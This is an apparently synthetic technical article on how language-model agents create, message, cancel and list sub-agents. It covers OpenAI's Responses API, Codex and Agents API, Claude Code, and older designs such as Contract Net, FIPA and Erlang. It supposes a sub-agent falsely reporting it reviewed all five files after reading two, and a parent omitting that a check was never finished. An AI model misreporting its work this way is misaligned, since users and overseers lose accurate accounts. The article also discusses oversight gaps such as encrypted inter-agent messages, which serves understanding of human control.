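# Creating, messaging, cancelling and finding sub-agents in language-model systems

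## Sub-agents and the four operations that manage them

A sub-agent is a language-model agent that another agent creates to do part of its work. By 2026 several widely used products offered sub-agents, including Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code and the interfaces developers use to access OpenAI's models. In these products, an agent can create other agents, send them messages, cancel them, and find out which agents exist. Most designs need a fifth operation, waiting for a result. These operations are older than language models, and programmers of telephone switches and distributed systems used similar ones decades ago.

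### Agents, harnesses and contexts

A language model takes in text and puts out text. A program turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model reads the text so far and writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as reading a file or running a command. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model reads again. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes this cycle as repeating until the model writes a response with no tool calls.

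The harness is the program that runs the loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness. It gives the harness six jobs: presenting observations to the model, assembling its context, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and checking the work against tests, permissions and budgets. It also stresses that a tool call is only a proposal, which the harness may validate, reject or repair. Creating a sub-agent is normally a tool call too, so a model cannot start another agent just by writing that it has done so; the harness must start it, and may refuse.

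The context is the text a model is given to produce its next output: its instructions, the conversation, and the results of earlier tool calls. The context window is the limit on its size. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines this limit as the maximum number of tokens (pieces of words) for one call to the model, counting both input and output. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving input and stopping to wait for more. Anthropic's documentation uses "turn" more narrowly, for a single pass through the agent loop. In the wider sense, one turn can include hundreds of tool calls, as OpenAI points out, and their results can fill the context window.

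An agent that delegates to a sub-agent is the parent, or orchestrator, and the sub-agent is the child. In many designs, a child can have children of its own.

### Why an agent would hand work over

The most common reason to use a sub-agent is to keep the parent's context clean. Every file an agent reads stays in its context window, and Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* notes that this slows responses and raises costs. A sub-agent can read forty files in its own context and return one paragraph. In *RocketSmith* (2026), a system in which agents design and manufacture rockets, the parent's conversation likewise receives only a summary of the sub-agent's final response. However, the parent loses whatever the summary leaves out unless it asks again.

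Sub-agents can also work at the same time. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for its Responses API recommends them for work that splits into independent parts, such as exploring separate areas of a large codebase or testing several explanations of a fault. It recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before or when agents would conflict over the same files, and it warns that sub-agents can use more tokens.

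A third reason is specialisation. A child can have fewer tools than its parent, or different ones, and can run on a cheaper model. Experiments are needed to determine whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

### Creating a child

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, give the cleanest statement of what "create" needs. They describe any agent as a tuple

Φ = (I, C, T, M),

where I is the instruction, including what counts as success, C the context the agent starts with, T its set of tools, and M the model. The orchestrator in their system has just two actions, Delegate(Φ) and Finish(y), where y is the final answer. A child runs on model M, can use only the tools in T, and sees only I and C. It returns a short summary of the result, any files or references it produced, and error messages if it failed.

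Products usually fix part of the tuple in advance. In OpenAI's Responses API, every child gets the same model and tools as the parent, so the parent chooses only the task and how much of the conversation to pass on. According to Anthropic's documentation, a file written beforehand in Claude Code can set a child's tools, model and standing instructions, and the parent then writes the task.

The parent can create two kinds of child, depending on its choice of C. A fresh child starts with the task and some standing material, but none of the parent's conversation. A forked child starts with a copy of some or all of that conversation. Forking suits work that would take too long to explain, and Anthropic notes that a fork can cost less than a fresh child needing the same background, because the harness can reuse stored computation for the shared text. However, *Async subagents*, from the documentation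 of the agent-building framework LangChain, notes that the fork does not receive the parent's later messages, and that if the parent has already compressed its history, the fork gets the compressed version.

Creating an agent in either way is called spawning. It often returns a handle, the name or identifier that other agents use to address the child. OpenAI uses readable paths such as `/root/reviewer/tester` as handles, while LangChain uses the identifiers of threads on a server. LangChain lists a known problem in which the parent's model shortens or reformats an identifier, so that later attempts to check on the child or cancel it fail.

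A handle confirms that the harness accepted the launch request, but the child may not have started yet. In LangChain, for example, new launches wait in a queue when the pool of workers is full.

### Blocking and background calls

Some calls return no handle because the parent waits for the child to finish. In Docker's *Background Agents Tool*, `transfer_task` blocks until the child has finished, while `run_background_agent` returns a task identifier and lets the parent continue. *Quine* (2026) runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, and a parent uses the system's own commands either to wait for its child or to leave it running in the background. The child reports its outcome through an exit status.

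Blocking is easier to get right, since the parent's next input is the child's result, but the parent cannot act while it waits. Schmid (2026) observes in *How Agents Manage Other Agents* that if the child misunderstood the task, the parent finds out when the result arrives. Messaging, cancelling and listing are therefore useful mainly when children run in the background, which is Claude Code's default. The result then reaches the parent as a notification in a later turn. LangChain warns that some parents check on a child repeatedly right after launching it, which turns a background call back into a blocking one.

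### Messaging, waiting, cancelling and discovering

Messaging a sub-agent takes a handle and some text, but the effect varies between systems. OpenAI's `send_message` places the text in the recipient's mailbox, a queue that holds messages until the agent reads them, without starting a new turn. Its `followup_task` assigns more work and starts or resumes a turn. By default, LangChain's update operation interrupts the child's current run and restarts the child with its full history plus the new instructions, though a setting queues the update instead. A queued correction may reach the child after it has finished the wrong job. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the sender can also choose between `send`, which returns immediately, and `ask`, which blocks until a reply comes.

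Waiting pauses the parent until something arrives or a time limit passes. OpenAI's `wait_agent` waits for any update in the caller's mailbox, not just a final result. A second OpenAI guide, also titled *Multi-agent*, covers a newer interface in which OpenAI's own harness runs the whole session. It states that a completed create or wait action does not mean the sub-agent finished its task.

Cancellation can be cooperative or forced. Cooperative cancellation is a request to stop, which the child or its harness acts on at the next safe point. A forced stop ends the child without its cooperation. Cancellation methods also differ in what they preserve. For example, OpenAI's `interrupt_agent` ends the active turn but keeps the child's context, so the parent can give it more work later. Neither kind of cancellation reverses what the child has already done, such as writing files or sending emails.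 A run can also pass through several states between the cancellation request and its actual end.

Discovery can mean listing the agents already running or finding one suited to a task. OpenAI's `list_agents` does the first, returning the tree of agents with each one's status and the last task message it received. Claude Code does the second by comparing the task with short descriptions of the available kinds of sub-agent. Finding agents that other organisations run takes more machinery. A list of running agents can go out of date as soon as the parent has read it, so LangChain's standing instructions to the parent include the sentence "task statuses in conversation history are always stale."

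### Three reviewers of a code change

In an example from OpenAI's Responses API guide, a parent uses three children to review a code change, one each for correctness, security and missing tests. The pseudocode below adds some complications to this example. All three children start fresh and run in the background. Child `c` may write draft tests. An arrow marks what the harness returns to the parent.

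```
1  a = create("check correctness",  diff, [read, run_tests],        large_model)
   b = create("check security",     diff, [read, search],           large_model)
   c = create("find missing tests", diff, [read, write, run_tests], small_model)


-> three handles
2  message(b, "look only at the login code")


-> queued
3  wait(300 seconds)                   -> report from a
4  wait(300 seconds)                   -> timed out
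5  cancel(c)                           -> request accepted
6  list()                              -> a finished, b running, c stopping
7  wait(300 seconds)                   -> report from b
8  combine(report_a, report_b)
```

To say that the parent "knows" something means here that its context contains the fact.

| Step | What the parent knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create | The harness accepted three requests | Whether any child has begun, or has understood its task |
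| 2. Redirect | The message is in `b`'s mailbox | Whether `b` has read it, and how much of the wider review `b` had already done |
| 3. Wait | What `a` reported, and that its turn is over | Whether the report is right, and what `a` skipped |
| 4. Wait | No update came in 300 seconds | Whether `b` and `c` are slow, stuck or waiting for a person's approval |
| 5. Cancel | The harness took the request | Whether `c` has stopped, and what it wrote first |
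| 6. List | Three statuses at one moment | Whether they still hold |
| 7. Wait | What `b` reported | Whether `b` followed the new instruction throughout |
| 8. Combine | Two reports, and that none covers missing tests | Whether `c` had found anything before it stopped |

Step 5 is the weak point. Children `b` and `c` have been silent for equally long, and the parent picks `c` because looking for missing tests ought to be the shorter job. That is a guess. A status of "running" does not separate a stuck child from a slow one. Some harnesses offer better evidence: Docker's has a tool for viewing a child's live output, and LangChain reports a child that has paused for approval as "waiting". (The parent cannot give that approval, which is a matter for the user.)

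A cancelled child's unfinished work can still affect the parent. In OpenAI's newer interface the parent and its children share one filesystem, so a test file that `c` left half-written would still be there the next time anyone ran the tests. The parent might mistake the resulting failure for a fault in the code under review. Step 8 also doesn't protect the user by itself, because the review will look complete if the parent's final answer leaves out that the search for missing tests was never finished.

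The parent's model has to do all this bookkeeping. Schmid estimated in May 2026 that the strongest models could manage perhaps two to four such long-lived children tolerably. He said smaller models lost track of which child had which context, or left children running after they were no longer needed. He gave no measurements for either claim.

### Two tests for any design

It is easy to offer operations with these names, so the names alone establish little. It matters, among other things, whether an operation does what it reports. A parent that reads "cancelled" may start a replacement immediately, and if the old child is still running, two agents will be editing the same files.

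The other test is whether a person can see the agents and stop them. A parent that combines reports correctly may still leave its user not knowing how many agents ran or what they did. OpenAI's newer interface announces each new sub-agent in a stream of events and saves turns for later inspection, although the stream does not include a full transcript of what the agents wrote to one another. A stop may not last, because in some designs a message from the parent wakes a stopped child. In Claude Code, a message from the parent can resume a child that the parent's model stopped, but if the user stopped the child, the harness rejects the message and notifies the parent that the agent was cancelled.

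## Older designs: Contract Net, FIPA and Erlang

In 1980 Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol, which let one program find another, give it a task, message it during the work and cancel the task. Two other designs, the FIPA agent standards from around 2000 and the programming language Erlang, specify things that Smith's protocol left open, mainly who may stop an agent and how a parent detects that its child has terminated. All three were designed for workers that run code a programmer wrote, and some of their solutions depend on that.

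### Contract Net: finding and assigning in one negotiation

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of processors, or nodes, that solve a problem together without shared memory or a central controller. The node that has a task is its manager, and the node that carries it out is the contractor. These roles are not fixed, so a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the pieces.

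Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Some nodes have sensors, and others have the processing power to interpret what the sensors pick up. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it starts a negotiation:

1. **Announcement.** Node 25 broadcasts the task. Its message gives the type of task and its own position, says who may bid (nodes with a sensor, in area A), lists what a bid must contain, and sets a deadline.
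2. **Bid.** Node 42 replies with its position and its three sensors, S1, S2 and T1.
3. **Award.** Node 25 chooses bidders that together cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract that names only S1 and S2.
4. **Report.** The contractor sends back results, either in interim reports along the way or in a final one.

Finding a worker and assigning the task therefore happen in one exchange, without a directory, and both sides choose. The manager chooses sensor nodes that give good coverage of its area. Each node ranks the announcements it receives by distance and bids to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. Only idle nodes bid, so a bid is fresh evidence, though not proof, that a node is available. A node can have several bids outstanding and win more than one contract, in which case the later work waits in a queue.

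A bid can also request something the bidder lacks, such as a signal-processing routine, which the manager then sends with the award. In AOrchestra, described earlier, the parent alone decides what context the child starts with.

A manager may receive no bids because the suitable nodes are busy or rank other tasks higher, or because no node is suitable. It can tell these cases apart by asking nodes to reply immediately with BUSY, LOW RANKING or INELIGIBLE. In the first two cases it can wait and announce the task again, and in the third it can loosen its requirements. If the manager has already chosen a node, it can skip the negotiation and send a directed award, which the node may refuse with a reason. A directed award is the closest match to a parent giving work to a sub-agent it already knows.

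The manager cancels a contract by sending a termination message, and the contractor stops the contract and any outstanding subcontracts. The protocol defines no reply that confirms the stop. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again, though Smith says little about how the manager detects the failure. He tested the protocol in a simulation and called his choices about bidding tentative.

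Contract Net has no operation for creating a worker. The nodes already exist, and awarding a task to one creates only a contract, with a unique name that later messages use.

### FIPA: a platform that registers and controls its agents

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Geneva association of companies and universities, wrote standards to let agents from different developers work together. Its Agent Management Specification (FIPA, 2001), then experimental, placed each agent on a platform managed by exactly one Agent Management System, even if the platform spanned several machines. An agent had to register with this system to get a valid identifier and use the platform's message service.

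The Agent Management System also keeps track of each agent's state. An agent can be initiated, active, waiting, suspended or, if it can move between platforms, in transit. The specification fixes who may cause each change:

| Transition | Effect | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Create, invoke | Sets up a new agent and starts it | The management system is responsible for creation |
| Wait | Active to waiting | The agent |
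| Wake up | Waiting to active | The management system |
| Suspend | Active to suspended | Either |
| Resume | Suspended to active | The management system |
| Move | Active to in transit | The agent |
| Execute | In transit to active | The management system |
| Quit | Ends the agent gracefully; the agent can ignore it | The management system can request it |
| Destroy | Ends the agent by force; the agent cannot ignore it | The management system |

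An agent can put itself to sleep but cannot wake itself, and a message doesn't wake it either. While an agent is waiting or suspended, the message service holds or forwards its messages, much as OpenAI's `send_message` only queues text.

Quit and destroy are the cooperative cancellation and forced stop of the previous section, and FIPA gave the platform's authority the power to force a stop. That helps a person who wants to see and stop the agents. The management system's record of an agent holds its identifier, owner and state, and other agents can search these records if the system allows it. However, the record has no field for a parent, so an operator who destroys one agent would need another source to find the agents working on its behalf. FIPA also let agents exchange messages directly, by any means they support, so an operator who controls the message service does not control all communication.

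Cancelling a task is separate from ending an agent. FIPA's Request Interaction Protocol (2002) lets the agent that requested an action cancel the request at any point. The other agent must reply that the interaction is over or that the cancellation failed, a confirmation that Contract Net lacked. But the protocol explicitly leaves out the effects of cancelling an action, so it gives no rule for handling a file that a cancelled task has left half written.

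FIPA provided two directories for finding agents. The Agent Management System lists agents by name, and the Directory Facilitator lists them by the services they offer. An agent registers a description of its services with the facilitator. Another agent searches by sending a partly filled-in description, and the facilitator returns the entries that match every field given. In FIPA's example of a traffic-monitoring system, a search for the service type `description-delivery` with the property `camera-id` set to `camera1` would find the agent `CameraProxy1@foo.com`. A facilitator can pass the search on to other facilitators, with limits on how far it spreads and how many results come back.

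The searcher learns only what the other agent registered. FIPA states that the facilitator cannot guarantee that an entry is accurate, and that an agent may refuse to perform a service it advertises. Unlike in Contract Net, finding a worker and assigning the task are separate steps, and the worker may become busy or disappear between them. Present-day registries of Agent Cards also separate these steps.

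### Erlang: how a parent learns that a child has died

Erlang came out of work on telephone switches, which had to keep running when parts of their software failed. An Erlang program consists of many small processes. Calling `spawn(Module, Name, Args)` starts a new process that runs the named function, and returns its handle, a process identifier (pid). A sender puts a message in another process's queue and carries on without waiting.

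The delivery guarantee is weak. According to Erlang/OTP's *Processes*, part of the language's official documentation, messages from one process to another arrive in the order sent, if they arrive. A broken connection between machines can lose them, and a message to a dead process does not arrive at all. Erlang therefore gives processes two other ways to learn of a death:

- A **link** joins two processes in both directions. When one ends, the runtime (the software that runs Erlang programs) sends the other an exit signal containing the reason. If the reason is abnormal, the second process normally ends too. A process can instead choose to trap exits, which turns the signal into an ordinary message.
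- A **monitor** works in one direction. The watching process receives a `'DOWN'` message with the reason, and nothing else happens to it.

In Erlang, a parent can create a child and start watching it in one step with `spawn_link` or `spawn_monitor` (Armstrong, 2013, *Programming Erlang, 2nd Edition*). If it used two steps, the child could crash in between, and the parent would learn only that no such process exists.

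A supervisor is a process that starts, stops and watches other processes, and restarts them when they fail. Supervisors can supervise other supervisors, forming a tree. The tree below extends an example from Erlang/OTP's *OTP Design Principles* with a second worker, `log`, and a higher supervisor, `top`.

```
top
└── ch_sup      restart only the child that failed;
    │           at most 1 restart in 5 seconds
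    ├── ch3
    └── log
```

Suppose a programming error crashes `ch3`:

1. The process ends, with the error and its location in the code as the exit reason.
2. The runtime releases resources that `ch3` held, including any name it had registered, and then sends an exit signal to `ch_sup`, which has a link to it.
3. Because `ch_sup` traps exits, it survives and receives the signal as a message.
4. `ch_sup` starts `ch3` again with the same function and arguments. The new process has a new pid but can take the old name. Messages to the name now reach the new process, while messages to the old pid reach nothing. `log` keeps running throughout.
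5. If `ch3` crashes again within five seconds, `ch_sup` has reached its limit. It stops `log` and then ends itself.
6. `top` receives an exit signal from `ch_sup` and can restart that whole branch.

The runtime notifies the parent of the failure, so the child does not have to report its own crash. Repeated failures move up the tree to a supervisor that can restart more of the system. Links also protect against orphans, because if `ch_sup` crashed, its exit signal would end any linked worker that was not trapping exits.

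In Erlang, any process that knows another's pid can deliberately send it an exit signal, whereas FIPA reserved forced termination for the platform. A process that traps exits can survive most such signals, but not one sent directly with the reason `kill`.

When a connection between two machines fails, however, the exit signal has the reason `noconnection`. According to the Erlang/OTP documentation, the process at the other end may still be alive, so starting a replacement is risky. The runtime also cannot stop some long-running code written in other languages, so that code can keep running after its process has officially ended. A harness has a similar problem if it ends an agent's loop while a command the agent started is still running.

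Erlang also lets a process ignore replies that come too late. The process can include a temporary address, called an alias, with its request, and switch the alias off if it stops waiting. The runtime then discards any reply that arrives later. In the code-review example, this would keep reviewer `c`'s report out of the parent's context if it arrived after the parent had stopped waiting.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

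In the older designs, a program can check a task before anyone starts on it. In FIPA's example, a call for proposals to sell 50 boxes of plums contains the expression `(sell plum 50)`, in a vocabulary named `fruit-market`. A receiver that cannot interpret a message can return `not-understood`. Contract Net nodes likewise compare fixed fields, such as whether a node has a sensor. A parent language model instead describes the task in prose, and a child that misreads "check the login code" may do the wrong job. An advantage of prose is that nobody has to define a vocabulary first, which Smith acknowledged was difficult work left to the user. But a harness can check only the structured parts of a delegation, such as the list of tools, and not whether the child has understood the instruction.

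Restarting works in Erlang because the new process runs the same code from a known starting point. A fault caused by a rare combination of events will probably not recur. Supervisors limit restarts because a fault in the code itself will. A restarted sub-agent may choose different steps even from an identical prompt, because models usually generate text with some randomness. That may help it get past an obstacle, but it can also fail in a new way or edit files that the first attempt left alone. If the first attempt changed something outside its context, the second starts from a different situation and may repeat the first one's side effects.

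In 1980, Smith worried about saturating the communication channels, and designed announcements so that a node's communication processor could discard irrelevant ones without disturbing the work in progress. For a language model, the scarce resource is context, and a message that enters the child's context may affect everything the child does afterwards, including unrelated work. An Erlang process selects messages by their form and handles each with code written for it, but a model may mistake a comment for an order or apply a correction too broadly. Broadcasting every task to fifty models would be wasteful, but a harness could compare tools and permissions in ordinary code and consult only the models that qualify.

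The assumption about failure matters most. Erlang reports crashes reliably, but a normal exit means only that the process had no more code to run. By default, Contract Net files a contractor's report with the results, and in FIPA the worker itself states that an action is complete. None of the three designs verifies the work, which was more reasonable when programmers could test a worker's code in advance and expect it to behave the same way later. A sub-agent can read two of five files, report that it has reviewed all five, and end its turn normally. An Erlang-style supervisor would receive no sign of a fault. To catch the error, the harness, another agent or a person has to inspect the work, for instance by checking which files the sub-agent opened.

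## OpenAI's six hosted actions for sub-agents

OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which developers' programs send requests to its models, has a Multi-agent mode in which a model decides as it works when to start or stop sub-agents. In Erlang, by contrast, the programmer decides in advance when a supervisor should start or stop a process. A developer turns on Multi-agent mode by setting `multi_agent.enabled` to `true` in a request. The model that answers the request becomes the root agent and can create a tree of sub-agents. In July 2026 OpenAI offered the mode as a beta for its GPT-5.6 models. By November it had extended the beta to GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same six actions.

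OpenAI calls the actions "hosted" because its own servers carry them out. The developer's program receives a record of each call but must not execute it or send back a result. The program still runs any functions the developer has defined, such as a database lookup, when an agent in the tree calls one.

### What each action does to a turn

| Action | Effect | Effect on turns |
|---|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a sub-agent and gives it its first task | Starts the child's first turn |
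| `send_message` | Queues a message for an existing agent | None |
| `followup_task` | Gives more work to any existing agent except the root | Starts or resumes the recipient's turn |
| `wait_agent` | Waits for an update in the caller's own mailbox | Holds up the caller |
| `interrupt_agent` | Interrupts another agent and keeps its context | Ends that agent's active turn |
| `list_agents` | Returns the tree, each agent's status and its last task message | None |

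The difference between `send_message` and `followup_task` matters most when a child has already finished. Suppose the root in the code-review example learns that only the login code has changed, and uses `send_message` to tell the security reviewer. If the reviewer is still working, it can take the correction into account. If its turn has ended, the message stays in its mailbox, and a root that then calls `wait_agent` is waiting for a reply that no agent is writing. In that case, the root should use `followup_task` instead.

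OpenAI's guide does not specify when a working agent reads a queued message, or what happens to a child's current work if a follow-up task arrives mid-turn. A correction from the parent therefore may not reach the child before its next tool call.

If the root interrupts the reviewer and then sends a corrected task with `followup_task`, the files the reviewer has already read are still in its context, whereas a new child would have to read them again. But the reviewer also keeps its misunderstanding and any wrong conclusions it drew, so starting a new child is sometimes better. None of the six actions deletes an agent.

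In this mode, OpenAI's servers automatically compact each agent's context when it gets long, replacing older material with a shorter version. A child that the root resumes late in a long run may therefore have only a condensed record of its early work.

In Contract Net, terminating a contract also terminates its subcontracts. OpenAI says only that `interrupt_agent` ends one agent's active turn, not that it also stops that agent's children. After interrupting a reviewer, the root would need to call `list_agents` to find out whether the reviewer's child is still running.

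### How waiting can block a response

`wait_agent` can cause a deadlock over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol. An HTTP response ends only when every active agent has finished or paused for the developer's program to run a function. The program then runs the functions and sends the results in a new request, which lets the paused agents continue.

Suppose a child pauses for a database lookup while the root is in `wait_agent`:

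1. The root is still waiting, so the response cannot end.
2. The response has not ended, so the program cannot send the result of the lookup.
3. The child does not have the result, so it cannot send the update that the root is waiting for.

Since July, OpenAI has added a warning about this to one of its code samples. The sample now includes an instruction for the root to finish its turn without calling `wait_agent`, so the fix depends on the model following it.

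A WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, avoids the deadlock because the program can insert each result into a response that is still running. If a result arrives after the response has ended, the server returns it with the error `response_already_completed`, and the program has to send it again in a new request.

### Names, shared history and message types

The root agent is named `/root`, and each child's name extends its parent's, so `/root/reviewer/tester` is a child of `/root/reviewer`. Anyone who reads an agent's name can see which agent created it, whereas FIPA's record of an agent had no field for a parent.

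When a parent spawns a child, it uses the `fork_turns` parameter to set how much of its conversation the child receives. OpenAI's example uses the value `all`. The guide does not list the other values.

OpenAI automatically adds instructions to the context of the root and every sub-agent, and the developer cannot edit or remove them. According to these instructions, all agents in the team are equally capable and have the same tools. In the earlier code-review example, the security reviewer could only read and search. In this mode, it would also have any file-writing tools the developer gave the root, and the parent could only ask it not to use them.

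The added instructions also describe how messages look to the agent that receives them. Each message gives its type, its recipient, its sender and then the text. There are three types:

- **`NEW_TASK`** gives a sub-agent work to do. The root's instructions do not include this type, which fits the rule that no agent can send the root a follow-up task.
- **`MESSAGE`** carries other communication between agents.
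- **`FINAL_ANSWER`** carries a child's answer to its parent. The server delivers it as soon as the child writes its final response, so the child does not need a separate tool for reporting back.

A `FINAL_ANSWER` is final only for that turn. The parent can give the same child more work and later receive another `FINAL_ANSWER`. The instructions contain no rule for conflicting messages. If a parent and another sub-agent ask a child to do conflicting things, which request the child follows depends on its model.

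### Limits on the tree

The setting `max_concurrent_subagents` limits how many sub-agents can be active at once, and its default is 3. The limit covers all of the root's descendants, at any depth, but not the root itself, so with the default up to four agents can work at once. If the root has three active reviewers, the tree is already at this limit and has no room for a reviewer to add an active child.

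OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree, the total number of sub-agents a run creates, or the value of `max_concurrent_subagents`. A run with the default setting could therefore create dozens of sub-agents, three at a time. The Responses API's `max_tool_calls` setting, which caps tool calls, does not work in this mode. A developer can add an instruction, such as telling the model to spawn sub-agents only when the user asks for them. This may change what the model does, but the server does not enforce it.

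### A logged spawn and reply

OpenAI's guide includes a log in which the root creates one sub-agent and receives one message from it. Shortened, it looks like this:

```
1  multi_agent_call          call_spawn_a, made by /root
     action       spawn_agent
     task_name    agent_a
     fork_turns   all
     message      enc_...

2  multi_agent_call_output   call_spawn_a
     task_name    /root/agent_a

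3  agent_message
     author       /root/agent_a
     recipient    /root
     content      enc_...
```

In entry 1, the root requests a sub-agent named `agent_a` and passes on its whole conversation. The developer can read the name and the `fork_turns` value, but the task appears only as encrypted text beginning with `enc_`.

Entry 2 has the same call identifier, so the developer can match it to the request. It returns the child's full path, the handle the root will use from then on.

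Entry 3 is a message from the child to the root. Its content is also encrypted, and it has no readable field for the message type, so a developer who sees only this entry cannot tell whether `agent_a` has finished and sent its final answer or has only sent an interim message.

Because `fork_turns` is `all`, the child received the root's conversation. The developer has most of that conversation on record and can use it to work out most of the child's context, but does not have the instruction that told the child what to do with it.

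### From Codex's tools to the six actions

OpenAI developed an earlier set of these operations in Codex, its programming assistant. Vaughan (2026) explains in *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* that the command-line version of Codex manages its sub-agents from the user's computer, and that each sub-agent makes its own calls to the Responses API. Codex's earlier tools were `spawn_agent`, `send_input`, `wait` and `close_agent`. They match the tasks listed in OpenAI's *Multi-agents*, a Codex page from April 2026: spawning sub-agents, routing follow-up instructions, waiting for results and closing agent threads. The feature was then experimental, and a single wait could last up to an hour.

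Vaughan writes in *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI* that a new version in April replaced opaque thread identifiers with readable paths. It also added `send_message`, `list_agents` and `assign_task`; `followup_task` now does the job of `assign_task`. The older set had one tool for sending input, while the newer set has separate tools for queuing a message and assigning work. Vaughan also claims that older sub-agents could not receive instructions while they were working. That seems too strong, since OpenAI told users on its page that they could ask Codex to steer a running sub-agent.

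The six actions have no equivalent of `close_agent`. Codex limited the number of open threads, so closing a finished thread made room for another. The Responses API limits only active sub-agents, so a finished sub-agent can stay available without counting toward the limit. Shi, who read Codex's source code in June 2026, found a similar design, in which a sub-agent is a thread that other parts of the program can message, interrupt, list and restore. One shared controller tracks the whole tree.

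OpenAI was more cautious about nesting in Codex. By June, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, sub-agents were on by default, but Codex created them only when explicitly asked. The default settings allowed six open threads and one level of sub-agents, so sub-agents could not create their own. OpenAI advised users to keep that depth limit because deeper nesting could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, using more tokens, time and computing resources. It said the cap on threads did not remove this risk. The Responses API guide has no similar warning, although that mode allows any depth.

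Codex also has an experimental tool for large batches, `spawn_agents_on_csv`, which creates one worker for each row of a table. Each worker must call a reporting function exactly once. If a worker ends without doing so, Codex marks its row with an error. Codex can therefore detect a worker that ends normally without producing a result, which an Erlang supervisor would miss, but not one that reports a wrong result in the right format.

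### The Agents API

In September 2026 OpenAI launched the Agents API, which runs the Codex harness as a managed service, as OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* explains. A developer creates a session, which can continue over several tasks, and the harness gives the main agent tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt sub-agents. The settings differ from those of the Responses API and of Codex on the user's computer:

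| | Responses API | Codex, June 2026 | Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the harness | OpenAI | The user | OpenAI |
| Default limit | 3 active sub-agents | 6 open threads | 6 running sub-agents |
| Nesting | No fixed limit | One level by default | No limit stated |
| A child's tools | Same as the root's | Inherited, but a custom agent's file can change some of them | Inherited outside tools and web search, but no function tools |

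Sub-agents in the Agents API inherit the tools that the developer has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to outside services, and the credentials for those tools. Even a sub-agent with a narrow task can therefore use every connected service. Sub-agents in this API cannot call functions that the developer's own program runs. In the Responses API, those calls let the program inspect or refuse what a sub-agent is about to do. In the Agents API, a developer who wants that check on sub-agents must put it elsewhere, for example in the outside service.

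The main agent and its sub-agents share one filesystem, and the harness does not isolate their edits. OpenAI notes that agents editing the same files must therefore coordinate their changes.

OpenAI warns that a completed create or wait action does not mean the sub-agent has finished. This is especially relevant to programs that follow a session's events, because the stream sends an event when each coordination action is done. A program that treats a completed `create_subagent_call` as a completed task will show the task as finished when the sub-agent may have only just begun. The program needs to look for the sub-agent's result, even after a completed `wait_for_subagents_call`.

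### What a developer can read

In the Responses API, the developer can see which agent called each action, the names of new sub-agents and the direction of each message. The developer can also read calls to their own functions, because their program has to execute them. OpenAI's sample code prints text from sub-agents in a separate log, with each agent's name. But the messages between agents are encrypted, and the API does not offer its usual summaries of a model's reasoning in this mode. A program that saves only the entries as they arrive may miss some, so it needs to save the completed response as well.

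Codex users encountered this encryption in June 2026. Vaughan (2026) traces it to a code change that OpenAI merged on 5 June. When a parent calls `spawn_agent`, `send_message` or `followup_task`, OpenAI's servers encrypt the message before they return the call to Codex. Codex passes the encrypted text to the child, and the servers decrypt it when the child's model processes its input. A user's program therefore cannot review the instruction before the child receives it. Nobody can read it afterwards in the record on the user's computer either, because that record contains the encrypted version and an empty field where the readable text used to be.

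OpenAI had given no reason for the change when The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* appeared in July. According to that report, the encryption applied to two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, while the smaller Luna still used readable messages. OpenAI had also apparently returned GPT-5.5 to readable messages after a period in which users could not turn encryption off. Several developers reported that some handoffs failed because the system could not decrypt the message, even when parent and child used the same model. These individual reports do not show how often this happened.

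On 13 June Ignat Remizov, the chief technology officer of a payment company, asked OpenAI to keep a readable copy of each task on the user's computer alongside the encrypted one. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes his request, which would leave the encryption between agents in place. The request was still open in late July. Vaughan argues that without a readable copy, some companies cannot meet the record-keeping rules in Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act. That article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and Vaughan's argument assumes that it requires a record of the text of instructions between agents. Whatever the Act requires, a user whose sub-agent deletes the wrong file may be unable to tell whether the parent agent gave a bad instruction or the sub-agent misread a good one.

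A developer could ask the parent to record each task through an ordinary function call, whose contents are readable. But the record would be the parent's account of what it delegated, and the developer could not compare it with the encrypted message.

The Agents API lets developers inspect more, including the event stream, each sub-agent's saved history, which agent requested a new sub-agent and which agent ran a particular command. OpenAI states that the stream's entries for coordination actions can leave out the message content, so the stream is not a full transcript. According to the technical reference, the task in a create request can be either readable text or encrypted content. The saved history can therefore help a developer reconstruct what a sub-agent did, even if the developer cannot read its task.

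### What a developer can stop

Models call the six actions in the Responses API, and OpenAI's guide describes no direct way for developers to interrupt a single sub-agent. A developer can cancel the whole response, but only if the request set `background` to `true`, according to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*. The code samples in the Multi-agent guide do not set it, so a developer who copies them cannot cancel the response this way.

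Over HTTP, the developer can also stop agents that are waiting for a function result by not sending it. The agents stay paused until the program sends the result in a new request. Withholding the result does not stop a sub-agent that is using only tools on OpenAI's servers, such as web search, because that agent never waits for the developer's program.

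## Claude Code: named sub-agents, mailboxes and shutdown requests

Claude Code can divide work among ordinary sub-agents, which report to their caller, or among the members of an agent team. The session the user started is the team's lead, and the teammates are separate Claude Code sessions that can message one another and share a task list. In either case, the user can open an agent's transcript while it works and stop that agent without stopping the others. OpenAI's Responses API does not let a developer do this directly.

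Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams as experimental. They are off unless the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_EXPERIMENTAL_AGENT_TEAMS` to `1`, and they work only in interactive sessions.

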